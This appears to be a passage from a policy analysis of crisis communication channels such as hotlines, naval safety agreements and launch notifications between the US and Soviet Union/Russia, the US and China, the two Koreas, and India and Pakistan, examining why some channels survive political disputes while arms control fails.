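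Eaton and Engers (1994), in *Threats and Promises*, study a similar bluff over pollution. One country offers to pay another not to pollute, but does not know how much the other gains from polluting. A country that gains only a little may reject a fair offer and pollute anyway, hoping for a better offer next time. The same reasoning applies to a channel that B dislikes by either 1 or 5, when A does not know which and would lose 20 without the channel. Compared with offering a concession of 5, offering 1 saves A 4 if B's dislike is mild, but leaves A worse off by 15 if the dislike is strong, because B refuses and A loses 20. In their two-round model, A should therefore offer 5 in both rounds whenever it thinks the chance of strong dislike is above 4/19, or about 21%. B then receives 5 each time, even if it would have settled for 1. Eaton and Engers also find that the country making the offers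 would sometimes do better if it could commit to making none.

Uncertainty affects threats as well as offers. Oye stresses that a government must be able to recognize bad behaviour to answer it in kind. A missed call might be a refusal, a technical fault or the result of an officer being afraid to wake a general. If one government mistakes a fault for the start of a closure and retaliates, both can lose a channel that neither meant to threaten.

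The model leaves out third parties. If B's neighbours would lose another 1,000 from escalation, a year's closure adds 20 to their expected losses, but B has no reason to take this into account unless they give it one. They may press B to reopen the line or offer to carry messages themselves. If a neutral government could do the job half as well as the channel, A would lose only 10 from a closure, and B could demand less. But third parties can also strengthen B's bargaining position. If B has similar disputes with other rivals, it can say that giving way to A would encourage them. Schelling attributes this advantage to any party that is bargaining on several fronts. And if A promises to fly fewer patrols, its allies near B may feel less safe and try to undermine the bargain.

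The shared loss of 30 a year is an average of a 2% chance of losing 1,500 and a 98% chance of losing nothing. At that rate, two governments could keep the channel closed for ten years and have about an 82% chance of avoiding any extra escalation. They might then conclude, reasonably but wrongly, that they had never needed the channel.

The chance of an incident may also rise above 10%, since the quarrel that closed the channel can bring more ships and aircraft into contact. If it rises to 30%, A loses 60 a year and B loses 30 while the line stays closed. B's leader, who would lose 15 by backing down, should now prefer to reopen it. But he has to notice that the danger has grown, and A may take the offer to reopen as a sign that more pressure would win more. Schelling saw a similar difficulty after any failed threat. Both sides would like to undo the commitment, but they disagree about how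 and may be unable to work together. If an incident happens while they are still arguing, they will have to handle it without the channel.

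## The US–Soviet and US–Russian record

In the model, two governments that both want a crisis channel can still lose it in a quarrel over something else. Washington and Moscow have kept most of their crisis channels in the sixty-odd years since they opened the hotline, even though they have quarrelled often and several of their arms-control agreements have failed or lapsed. The record covers only one pair of rivals, each able to destroy the other, but few other pairs have tested separating crisis channels from arms control for as long.

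### How the channels began

The 1963 hotline memorandum listed no specific emergencies, but the two governments agreed on some in 1971. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, early sessions of the SALT talks showed that both delegations worried about accidental war, so they set up one group to update the hotline and another to draft an agreement on nuclear accidents. Both agreements took effect on signing in Washington on 30 September 1971, almost eight months before the talks produced any limits on weapons.

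Under the accidents agreement, each government must tell the other at once about any unexplained or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. It must do the same if its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk. It must announce any planned launch of a missile that will leave its territory in the other's direction. Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline. The agreement has no expiry date, and none of its duties depends on a SALT treaty.

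The Incidents at Sea Agreement came from the navies. American and Soviet warships scraped hulls in the Sea of Japan in 1967, and the State Department proposed talks on safety at sea the next year, according to a book review from Air University, a US Air Force college. John Warner, a senior civilian in the Navy Department, led the American negotiators. He and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, commander of the Soviet Navy, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, the day before Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the first SALT agreements. The naval agreement was a separate text, but both governments finished it in time for the same summit.

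The 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement does not limit the size of either fleet. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, according to the Federation of American Scientists, an American research group. Naval attachés pass on information about incidents, and the two sides meet every year for a review. The first review led to a protocol of 22 May 1973, in which they also promised not to simulate attacks on each other's nonmilitary ships.

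The idea for the risk-reduction centres came partly from the Reagan administration's consultations with Warner, by then a senator, and Senator Sam Nunn. Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed in November 1985 to have experts study it. Secretary of State George Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed the agreement on 15 September 1987, and the centres opened on 1 April 1988. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* shows that they were at first required to carry only the missile-launch notices from the 1971 and 1972 agreements, though the two governments could extend the list. They soon added notifications for the INF Treaty of December 1987, which banned their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, and later those for START, which cut long-range weapons.

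The launch-notification agreement of 1988 began as part of an arms-control treaty. Reagan had proposed in 1982 that each side announce every launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine, and negotiators included this in the joint draft of START. In May 1988, with START still unfinished, Washington suggested signing that part as a separate agreement. Soviet negotiators accepted the idea on a Sunday, the START delegations completed the text, and Shultz and Shevardnadze signed it in Moscow on Tuesday, 31 May (Reagan Library, 1988). The agreement, which preceded START by three years, requires at least 24 hours' notice of the launch date, launch area and impact area.

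### SALT II and Afghanistan

Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and it never ratified the treaty. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, Article XVI of SALT II would have required each side to give notice before launching several land-based intercontinental missiles at once, or a single one that would fly beyond its own territory. Neither government objected to that article in particular, but it had no legal force because it was part of an unratified treaty. The two countries did not agree to announce all their strategic launches until 1988.

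The naval reviews narrowly survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the USS *Harlan County* went to the Barents Sea to observe Soviet antisubmarine exercises, and the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules around it. The naval historian Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the next review, due in Moscow on 12 May. Pentagon officials had already thought of postponing it over Afghanistan or moving it to Vienna. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against a delay because Moscow might call it a breach and insist on renegotiating the agreement. He also pointed out that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow and complained about the treatment of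 the *Harlan County*.

The Americans turned down the more extravagant entertainment, which annoyed their Soviet hosts, who kept reminding them that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Visiting Soviet officers toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian and a home and garden store in Virginia. The reviews still stayed cordial. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters that some patterns of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them. In return, American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers.

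### The walkout of 1983 and the missed review of 1985

In November 1983, as new American missiles began arriving in Western Europe, Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks on intermediate-range weapons. In December they refused to set a date for resuming the strategic arms talks, and nuclear negotiations did not restart until March 1985. During this gap, on 17 July 1984, the two governments agreed to add high-speed fax to the hotline. Reagan had proposed the upgrade in May 1983, before the walkout. The agreement therefore shows that the two sides could finish work on a crisis channel while they were not negotiating about nuclear weapons. It is weaker evidence of whether they would have begun the work then.

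The next channel to run into trouble was the annual US–Soviet naval review on safety at sea, which had the least connection to arms control. On 24 March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot and killed Major Arthur Nicholson, an American liaison officer, and Moscow neither apologized nor compensated his family. In protest, Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger had the social events removed from that year's review in Washington, and the Soviet delegation then cancelled. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea* reported that the two navies had never before missed a scheduled review.

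The Los Angeles Times editorial *Weinberger Scuttles Sense* criticized Weinberger for acting over the Navy's protests and without consulting Shultz or the national security adviser. It argued that he had gained nothing by linking the killing to the naval talks. Soviet officers had accepted plainer hospitality for several years, so the lost dinners were probably not their government's only reason for cancelling. Skipping one meeting also let the Soviets answer Weinberger while giving up little. Both governments still called the talks important and promised to look for another date. The agreement stayed in force, and the two navies still held their annual review in Moscow on 25 July 2018, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018).

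The same killing led to new contacts elsewhere. NZPA's *Shooting leads to talks* reported that Shultz and the Soviet ambassador agreed within about a week that the two countries' army commanders in Europe would meet to prevent similar incidents. In June, American and Soviet officials signed an understanding on the 1971 accidents agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reported that they signed it in the Standing Consultative Commission, which also reviewed compliance with the SALT treaties. An arms-control body was therefore handling a crisis agreement in the same season that the navies, which had their own agreement and staff, failed to meet.

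### Military lines for Syria and Ukraine

After the Cold War the two militaries also set up deconfliction lines, which help commanders operating in the same area keep their forces apart. They opened one in September 2015 between American officers in Qatar and Russian officers in Syria, when both countries were flying combat missions over Syria. Russia announced that it was suspending the line in April 2017, after American missiles hit a Syrian air base, and again that June, after an American fighter shot down a Syrian jet. Russia was openly using the line as leverage, although American commanders said after the June announcement that the two sides were still talking. Russian pilots also needed the line, because both air forces were still flying over Syria.

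Washington and Moscow created another line at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They kept it open but made little use of it in the war's first months. In November an American official told Reuters that they had used it only once, when the Americans raised concerns about Russian operations near Ukrainian infrastructure. They did not use it that month when a Ukrainian missile landed in Poland, a NATO member.

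Contact between senior officers was less durable. The two countries suspended high-level military dialogue in the autumn of 2021, before the invasion, though Winkler mentions an hour-long conversation between their defence chiefs in 2022. On 5 February 2026, they agreed to restore regular contact after meetings in Abu Dhabi, where American, Russian and Ukrainian officials were discussing an end to the war. New START expired the same day, as CBS News' *U.S. and Russia agree to resume high-level military-to-military communication* noted.

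The restored military dialogue between the US and Russia is tied to wider talks. In Business Standard's *US, Russia agree to restart military dialogue after Ukraine negotiations* (2026), the US European Command described it as a consistent link while the parties work towards peace. If the peace talks collapse, the two governments may find it harder to keep the military dialogue going.

### The end of New START

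New START, which the US and Russian presidents signed in April 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, a factbox from the Russian state news agency TASS, traces the treaty's decline. In August 2022, Russia closed its sites to American inspectors. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, without withdrawing, and the exchange of treaty data broke down.

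Moscow said at the time that it would keep announcing missile launches under the 1988 agreement, and Sullivan later said the same for Washington. He also promised that Washington would keep announcing major strategic exercises. That duty comes from a separate agreement, in force since 1 January 1990, under which each country gives 14 days' notice of one large exercise a year involving heavy bombers (Nonproarchive's *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990)). The two governments had sent both the treaty data and the launch notices through the risk-reduction centres. They now stopped sending the treaty data but planned to keep sending launch notices through the same centres.

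In September 2025 Putin offered to respect New START's numerical limits for a year after it expired if the United States did too. Trump praised the idea, but Washington gave no official answer. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without a binding limit on their nuclear forces for the first time since 1972. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two sides were holding no dialogue on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

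On the day New START expired, the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko urged both governments to keep exchanging launch notices. In TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026), he described the practice as a New START requirement. But the 1988 agreement also requires it and has no expiry date.

### What still works in late 2026

The launch notices continued after New START ended. On 12 August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to give a day's notice of long-range missile and space launches. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the appeal as legally unsound and said it was not meant for Russia, which already exchanges such notices with the United States (Vedomosti's *МИД заявил о несостоятельности призывов США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026)). The ministry referred to bilateral notification agreements without naming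 the 1988 agreement, which covers these launches. That agreement requires both sides to send the notices through the risk-reduction centres, so the link between the centres is presumably still working.

The restored military contact also seems active. On 10 November General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands NATO and US forces in Europe, said he expected further progress on military questions in the Abu Dhabi talks, according to Vedomosti's *Главком сил НАТО в Европе рассчитывает на прогресс в военных переговорах* (2026).

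The naval agreement is harder to judge. Winkler treated it as still in force in 2022, though he thought the invasion of Ukraine could justify withdrawing from it. Ships may follow its rules even if officers have stopped meeting, but it was useful for settling complaints because of the annual reviews. Neither government has announced that it is giving up the original hotline. A quiet hotline is difficult to assess from outside, because test messages can go through every day while leaders have nothing they want to say to each other.

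### Why these channels survived

These channels may have survived because they have separate legal texts, professional staff or low costs, or because the two countries are equally vulnerable. The agreements differ enough to allow some comparison of these explanations.

| Agreement | Legal text | Negotiators and staff | Agenda | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents and hotline, 1971 | Separate | SALT delegations | Accidents and urgent messages | Still in force after the SALT agreements ended |
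| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Separate | Navies | Conduct at sea | Review missed in 1985; in force in 2022 |
| Hotline fax, 1984 | Separate | Outside the suspended nuclear talks | Urgent messages | Agreed during the break in nuclear talks |
| Risk-reduction centres, 1987 | Separate | Own offices, whose staff also join negotiations | Shared with arms treaties | Lost treaty traffic, kept launch notices |
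| Launch notices, 1988 | Separate, taken from the START draft | START delegations | Launches only | Continued after New START expired |

All five agreements had their own text, which is suggestive but cannot explain much by itself because every case shares it. SALT II also provided for launch notices, but it placed them inside a treaty on weapons limits, and the Senate never brought them into force. The separate 1988 version has remained in use through the war in Ukraine and the end of New START. The comparison is imperfect because relations were much better in 1988 than in 1980, and because the SALT II notices never took effect, so neither government had to stop a working practice.

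Keeping the launch notices in a separate 1988 agreement probably helps protect them, because ending them requires a separate decision. Putin's suspension of New START did not end them. To end them lawfully, Russia would have to give twelve months' written notice, and an official would have to explain why the Americans should no longer be told that a launch is a test. But either government could stop carrying out the 1988 agreement without withdrawing from it, as Putin did with New START.

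Equal vulnerability gives both governments a reason to want launch notices, since each could mistake the other's launch for an attack. In 2008 Russia stopped sending voluntary notices because the United States and others were not sending theirs, according to The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches*. The foreign ministry's stress on reciprocity in August 2026 fits that history. But the two countries were just as vulnerable when SALT II failed and New START lapsed, so vulnerability can explain why they wanted some contact but not why they kept one kind of agreement and lost another.

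Professional staff made a difference in the naval reviews. During the Cold War, the US Navy stamped review papers "US-USSR eyes only" so that an American officer could show a complaint to a Soviet admiral without showing it to the press. The U.S. Naval Institute, an independent forum for naval officers, quotes the diplomat Peter Schoette, who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s. He heard a Soviet admiral admit that a pilot had broken the rules and promise to punish him, which Schoette called unheard of in arms-control talks. Officers could be this frank because nobody was seeking political advantage. But their professionalism did not save the 1985 review once Weinberger had overruled the Navy. Arms-control negotiators also wrote the 1971 and 1988 agreements, which have lasted at least as well, so a channel does not seem to need its own negotiators.

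The launch notices also require very little of either side. For a launch from a submarine, a government can name a quarter of an ocean as the launch area without revealing the submarine's position. New START required it to admit foreign inspectors to its bases. A government angry with its rival can continue the notices far more easily than the inspections. However, a routine meeting that takes little effort to hold can also be skipped with little consequence, as the Soviet delegation found in 1985. Being easy to maintain protects a channel best when each message also has some immediate use to the sender, as a launch notice does.

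The strongest arrangement in this record is a separate agreement covering a message that both sides want to send, and both parts are necessary. SALT II provided for a useful notice, but the treaty containing it was vulnerable. A standalone project can also fail when the two sides cannot settle its details. Washington and Moscow tried to create a joint centre for exchanging launch data, which Pacific Forum's *The Pilot* lists among several failed attempts to go further than the 1988 agreement.

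### Did the channels lead to treaties?

Kennedy hoped that the hotline would lead to wider arms control, and the order of later agreements loosely fits that hope. The 1971 agreements came before the first SALT treaties, and the 1988 agreement on launch notices came before START. But in both cases the same delegations were negotiating the channel and the weapons limits, and they finished the easier part first. A general willingness to make deals could have produced both kinds of agreement. In the second case, the treaty talks contributed more to the channel than they gained from it, since the START negotiators had already drafted most of what the launch agreement needed.

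The risk-reduction centres more plausibly helped arms control. The two governments signed the INF Treaty less than three months after agreeing to open the centres, and they could send its inspection notices over the centres' dedicated link instead of building a new one. The centres later did the same for START and several other treaties. This helped the governments carry out treaties that their leaders had already decided they wanted. The channels also do not appear to have weakened the leaders' desire for treaties, because Reagan and Gorbachev were adding to them in the same years that they negotiated their largest cuts.

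Events since February 2026 have shown that a communication channel does little to produce arms limits when the governments do not want them. Russia and the United States kept exchanging launch notices, but in August they were still not discussing a new treaty. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) describes the prospects for reviving arms control between them as poor and recommends focused risk-reduction steps for that reason. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and committed their countries to talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit*, they set no timetable.

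## Channels suspended in political disputes: China, the Koreas, India and Pakistan

Washington and Moscow have seldom shut a crisis channel to punish each other, though Russia announced such suspensions over Syria. China has refused military contact with the United States several times since 2022, and North Korea stopped answering the South on four occasions between 2016 and 2023. By contrast, the Indian and Pakistani armies kept a telephone line open in May 2025 while they were striking each other with missiles, and used it to agree to stop the fighting.

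### What China cancelled in August 2022

On 5 August 2022, two days after Nancy Pelosi left Taiwan, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022) announced eight countermeasures. China cancelled three military dialogues with the United States and suspended cooperation in five civilian areas, including drug control and climate change.

The three military items were all scheduled conversations. One was a talk between theatre commanders, the officers who run each country's forces in a region. The translation in China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan* (2022) calls it a phone call. Another was an annual meeting between the two defence departments, which Beijing had never called off in seventeen years, according to South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi’s Taiwan trip*. The last was the yearly meeting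 on safety at sea under the 1998 maritime agreement. That meeting had also failed in 2020, when the two sides could not agree on an agenda and the Chinese officers did not turn up for the video call.

China did not cancel its hotlines with the United States, and its list of cancellations leaves out the direct lines between defence ministers and between chiefs of staff. In Defense One's *In ‘Irresponsible Act,’ China Trims Defense Communications with US* (2022), White House spokesman John Kirby said he believed senior officers could still talk if they needed to. But Chinese officers had ignored several Pentagon calls that same week. Beijing had formally ended meetings that could wait, while the emergency lines stayed in place but went unused.

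The foreign ministry gave a reason for the measures but did not say what would end them. Wu Qian, a defence ministry spokesman, described them to China Daily as a "necessary warning". If so, they were meant to discourage the next visit. In April 2023 Pelosi's successor, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California instead of going to Taipei, and Beijing may count that as a success. But on the day it announced the measures, Beijing also sent 68 aircraft and 13 warships into the Taiwan Strait, which probably worried people in Taipei far more than the loss of an annual meeting between defence officials.

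The freeze was partial. US defence secretary Lloyd Austin met his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, that November, according to an article from George Washington University.

### The balloon call of February 2023

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. In Senate testimony, Ratner (2023), the Pentagon's senior official for the Indo-Pacific, said his department had immediately requested a call between Defense Secretary Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei, but China declined.

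The Chinese defence ministry confirmed the US request for a call five days later and explained its refusal. Its spokesman, Tan Kefei, said that shooting down what he called a civilian airship had not created the "due atmosphere" for a conversation (Mo, 2023, *China rejects US call for phone talks*). The equipment apparently worked, and Wei had chosen not to talk, though people often describe this as a phone that nobody picked up, and The Christian Science Monitor wrote that the call "went unanswered".

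The arrangements for the line make it easy to refuse a call. Under the 2008 agreement, an American call goes first to a telecommunications office in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, where staff can decide whether to forward it to the military. Kurt Campbell, then a White House official, said in 2021 that the couple of times Washington had tried the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

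Beijing demanded nothing in exchange for taking the call about the balloon, and had little it could demand, because the balloon was already in the sea. Refusing the call let it show displeasure and probably did little harm, because nobody had been aboard and neither military was about to fire again. If a collision had killed two aircrews, a refusal could have left each government guessing what the other would do next.

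### The sanctions on Li Shangfu

In the spring of 2023, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin proposed meeting China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore. Li had become minister in March and had been under US sanctions since 2018 for overseeing an arms purchase from Russia. According to BNN Bloomberg's *US says China declined request to meet Austin in Singapore*, Beijing wanted Washington to lift the sanctions first.

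Lifting the sanctions briefly seemed possible. When a reporter asked Joe Biden whether he would lift them so that the two men could meet, he replied that this was "under negotiation right now". The State Department then said that it was not considering the idea (Taipei Times, 2023). The Pentagon maintained that the sanctions did not prevent talks.

The Chinese military turned the meeting down on 29 May. In the South China Morning Post's *Chinese, US defence chiefs are in Singapore for Shangri-La Dialogue*, Chinese general He Lei said he thought China had never before used the word "reject" with the US military. Austin and Li shook hands at the conference but had no substantial exchange.

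This demand should have had a better chance than most because it concerned one man, it would not have required the United States to move any ships or aircraft, and Washington clearly wanted the meeting. But lifting the sanctions would have taught Beijing that refusing meetings brings concessions, and members of Congress would probably have objected.

By August China was citing more obstacles. In South China Morning Post's *China spells out ‘obstacles’ to resuming high-level military talks with the US*, Wu named American military aid to Taiwan and patrols near China as well as the sanctions. He also maintained that military communication "has not stopped", and confirmed that China had just attended a conference of defence chiefs in Fiji co-hosted by the United States. American officials complained that Chinese commanders were not answering their calls. Both statements could be true, since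 Chinese officers could attend a conference with 27 countries and still refuse phone calls from the Americans.

### The restoration of November 2023

Biden and Xi ended the fifteen-month freeze at a summit in California on 15 November 2023. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they agreed to resume high-level military communication and all three cancelled dialogues. Biden repeated that the American one-China policy had not changed. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to resume high-level military-to-military communication* (2023) added that contact would resume "on the basis of equality and respect". Beijing could present this phrase as a gain, although it committed Washington to nothing specific.

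The dispute over Li had ended incidentally when China removed him from office in October, with the American sanctions still in place. After the summit, an American official quoted in PBS's *Biden meets with China's President Xi Jinping at APEC meeting* said that Austin could meet the next Chinese minister once Beijing named one.

The clearest American concession concerned drugs, one of the civilian items on the 2022 list. As the two countries resumed cooperation against fentanyl, Washington took a Chinese police forensics institute off a trade blacklist. Beijing had called the listing an obstacle to working together. Suspending the drugs cooperation therefore seems to have won China more than suspending the military talks. One explanation is that Washington badly needed Chinese help with fentanyl, while China had little need of American help. The two militaries, by contrast, were equally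 exposed to a collision.

Restoring the contacts took much longer than ending them. *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* (Kuramitsu, 2024) recounts that senior officers of the two militaries spoke by video on 21 December and that the defence departments met at the Pentagon in January. Officers resumed their work on safety at sea in April 2024. An American commander did not hold a video call with a Chinese theatre commander until September 2024, twenty-five months after Beijing cancelled that dialogue.

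### July 2024: arms control stops, military contact goes on

In July 2024, China put off further arms-control talks, this time suspending a capability negotiation. Its stated reason was American arms sales to Taiwan. Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists four packages that Washington had approved since the only round of talks, in November 2023. They total a little over $1 billion.

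The arms sales may not have been the only reason for the suspension. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, points to the disappointing results of earlier discussions between American and Chinese arms-control experts. Mallory Stewart, who led the American delegation in November, had admitted that the meeting produced little of substance, though she thought it unrealistic to expect more from a first encounter. Beijing therefore did not seem to value the talks much, which made them easy to suspend. But the suspension put little pressure on Washington, which approved about $2 billion more in arms for Taiwan that October.

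The military channels mostly stayed open. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) records the September video call between the American commander in the Pacific and the head of China's Southern Theatre Command, who then attended a conference in Hawaii. In October a working group discussed how the two militaries could communicate more in times of high tension, and in November officers held their talks on safety at sea. Contact between senior officials was less consistent. The Chinese military rejected a meeting with Austin in November and ignored a request for a call from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff late in the year.

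Chinese officers kept meeting their counterparts after China's diplomats stopped the arms-control talks. This is some of the best evidence that China can keep crisis channels and arms control apart when it wants to. It probably helped that the foreign ministry ran the arms-control talks, so stopping them did not require officers to cancel their own meetings.

The Pentagon is more critical of China's wider record. It thinks the cancellations show that Beijing uses military contact "to punish or reward" the United States and does not value it for its own sake. But it also says that Beijing considers engagement, especially at the working level, useful for judging American intentions. That may better explain the pattern in late 2024, when Chinese officers kept the meetings from which they could learn something, while their superiors declined the calls and visits that might have looked like a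 favour to Washington.

### Military channels in 2025 and 2026

Contacts between the two militaries increased after Donald Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025. The US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, saw the Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, in Kuala Lumpur the next day. Hegseth said the two sides should "set up" channels to prevent and calm incidents, according to TRT World's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels to ease tensions*. Several such channels already existed, the oldest from 1998, so he may have meant channels that people would answer.

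Defence policy talks followed in December. That month Washington approved more than $11 billion in arms for Taiwan, over ten times the total of the packages that preceded the 2024 suspension. Beijing responded with sanctions on American arms companies and large exercises around the island. The officers responsible for safety at sea still met in Hawaii in late May 2026, after Trump visited Beijing (Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026) gives the Chinese account). Arms sales evidently do not automatically end military contact. How much Beijing wants good relations at the time seems to matter more than the size of the sale.

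Yang Zhibin, who commands the Chinese forces opposite Taiwan, first met Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, at a conference in Canada that ended on 2 September. Hai (2026) argued in *Taiwan region must understand signals from the China-US theater commanders' meeting*, a commentary in the state-run Global Times, that "Communication is not compromise, much less a concession". An American advocate of separation could make the same argument. However, the commentary appeared shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, when Chinese newspapers had good reason to favor contact, and it is little evidence of what Beijing would do after another visit like Pelosi's.

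On 26 September the Chinese foreign ministry announced that China and the United States would speed up and complete a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, the working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. A few days later Stephen Orlins, who heads an American committee on relations with China, said that Hegseth and Paparo might soon visit China. Neither government had confirmed the visit, according to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Chief and US Pacific Command Head* (2026).

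### The Korean lines

More than forty telephone lines connect North and South Korea, most of them through Panmunjom, the meeting place inside the demilitarized zone. The two Red Cross societies opened the first in 1971. North Korea cut the lines six times between 1976 and 2013 and reconnected them each time.

In February 2016 Seoul responded to a North Korean nuclear test and rocket launch by shutting down the Kaesong industrial zone, a complex in the North where South Korean companies employed North Korean workers. The North then cut its government and military lines with the South, and for almost two years people at Panmunjom had to pass messages by megaphone. Kim Jong Un, the North Korean leader, reopened a line on 3 January 2018, when he wanted to send a team to the Winter Olympics in the South, but Kaesong stayed shut.

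The North cut the lines again in June 2020, over leaflets, and restored them on 27 July 2021 after Kim and the South Korean president, Moon Jae-in, had exchanged letters. Two weeks later it stopped answering calls in protest at a military exercise by South Korea and the United States. The exercise went ahead. Kim offered to restore the lines at the end of September, and officials were using them again on 4 October.

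In April 2023 the North again stopped answering calls and gave no explanation. Officials in Seoul said at first that there might be a technical fault. In June 2025 a new South Korean government switched off its cross-border loudspeaker broadcasts and asked activists to stop launching leaflets, but the North still did not answer.

### Did cutting the lines produce the leaflet law?

The events of 2020 look like the strongest case of a state cutting communication lines to force a concession. Defectors in South Korea had for years sent balloons over the border with leaflets attacking the Kim family. North Korea demanded that Seoul stop them and cut the lines, and South Korea passed a law against the launches by the end of the year. The order of events makes the connection between the cutoff and the law less simple.

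Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, issued the demand on 4 June. She warned that if Seoul did nothing, the North might close the joint liaison office in Kaesong, dismantle the industrial zone or abandon the two governments' 2018 military agreement. Within hours, South Korea's Unification Ministry said it was preparing legislation. North Korea cut the lines on 9 June and blew up the liaison office on 16 June. The National Assembly passed the law on 14 December, with penalties of up to three years in prison.

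Seoul had already promised the law before North Korea cut the lines and blew up the office, so neither act can have caused that promise. They might still have sped up the law's passage or kept the government from dropping it. Destroying the office was much more dramatic than cutting the lines, and it gave South Koreans reason to fear what might come next. But it also embarrassed Moon's government and made the law easier to attack as a surrender, so its net effect on the vote is hard to judge.

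Moon's own policy explains much more. In April 2018, he and Kim Jong Un signed a declaration at Panmunjom promising to end leaflets and loudspeaker broadcasts. People living near the border also wanted the balloon launches to stop, because North Korean soldiers had fired at balloons in 2014. Lawmakers had proposed restrictions before 2020 without success, but in April of that year Moon's party won a large majority and could for the first time pass such a law without the opposition.

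The threat of 4 June probably determined when Seoul acted, and Moon's policy and his new majority explain why it was willing and able to. Cutting the lines had little further effect visible in the record. The threat also covered far more than the phone lines, so the crisis channel alone does not account for whatever leverage the North had.

The North lost this gain in September 2023, when South Korea's Constitutional Court struck the law down as an excessive restriction on free speech. By then the North had already stopped answering calls, so Seoul was getting no contact in return for the law.

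The suspension had consequences in September 2020, when a South Korean fisheries official disappeared from his ship near the sea border and drifted into northern waters. North Korean troops found him and, some hours later, shot him dead. South Korean officers had intelligence that the North had found him but no working line to the northern military. They sent a message the next day through the United Nations Command, the American-led force that oversees the armistice and had its own phone line to the North. Moon later said he particularly regretted that the military line was blocked.

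A call might not have saved the man, because Seoul would have had to reveal what it knew and the North Korean troops might have shot him anyway. Three days after the killing, the North sent an apology from Kim Jong Un. The two leaders evidently still had a private way to exchange messages, but it did not help in the few hours when a call might have saved him.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India then suspended its participation in the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, closed the main land crossing, expelled Pakistan's military attachés and reduced embassy staff. Pakistan closed its airspace to Indian airlines and stopped trade. The two countries already had little political dialogue, since they had downgraded relations in 2019.

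Both armies kept the hotline between their directors general of military operations, but it did not prevent the fighting. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May. The Indian director, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, later said that he had tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart soon afterwards. The Pakistanis rebuffed him and told him to expect a severe response.

Three days later, after both sides had hit air bases, the Pakistani director called Ghai at 3:35 p.m. Indian time, and they agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m. Each side accused the other of violations that night, but the ceasefire held, and the two officers spoke again on 12 May to keep it going.

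The hotline's role in the ceasefire is disputed. Donald Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did and claimed that the United States had arranged it. India says the two armies agreed to it directly. American officials did call both capitals, and those calls may well have persuaded the leaders to stop fighting. The two armies still had to set a time and pass it to units along a long front, and the officers on the hotline could do that immediately.

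In February 2021, the same two offices had similarly announced after a hotline conversation that they would again observe the ceasefire in Kashmir. Officials from the two countries had reportedly met in secret beforehand. In South Asia, the hotline seems to work best for carrying out decisions that others have already made.

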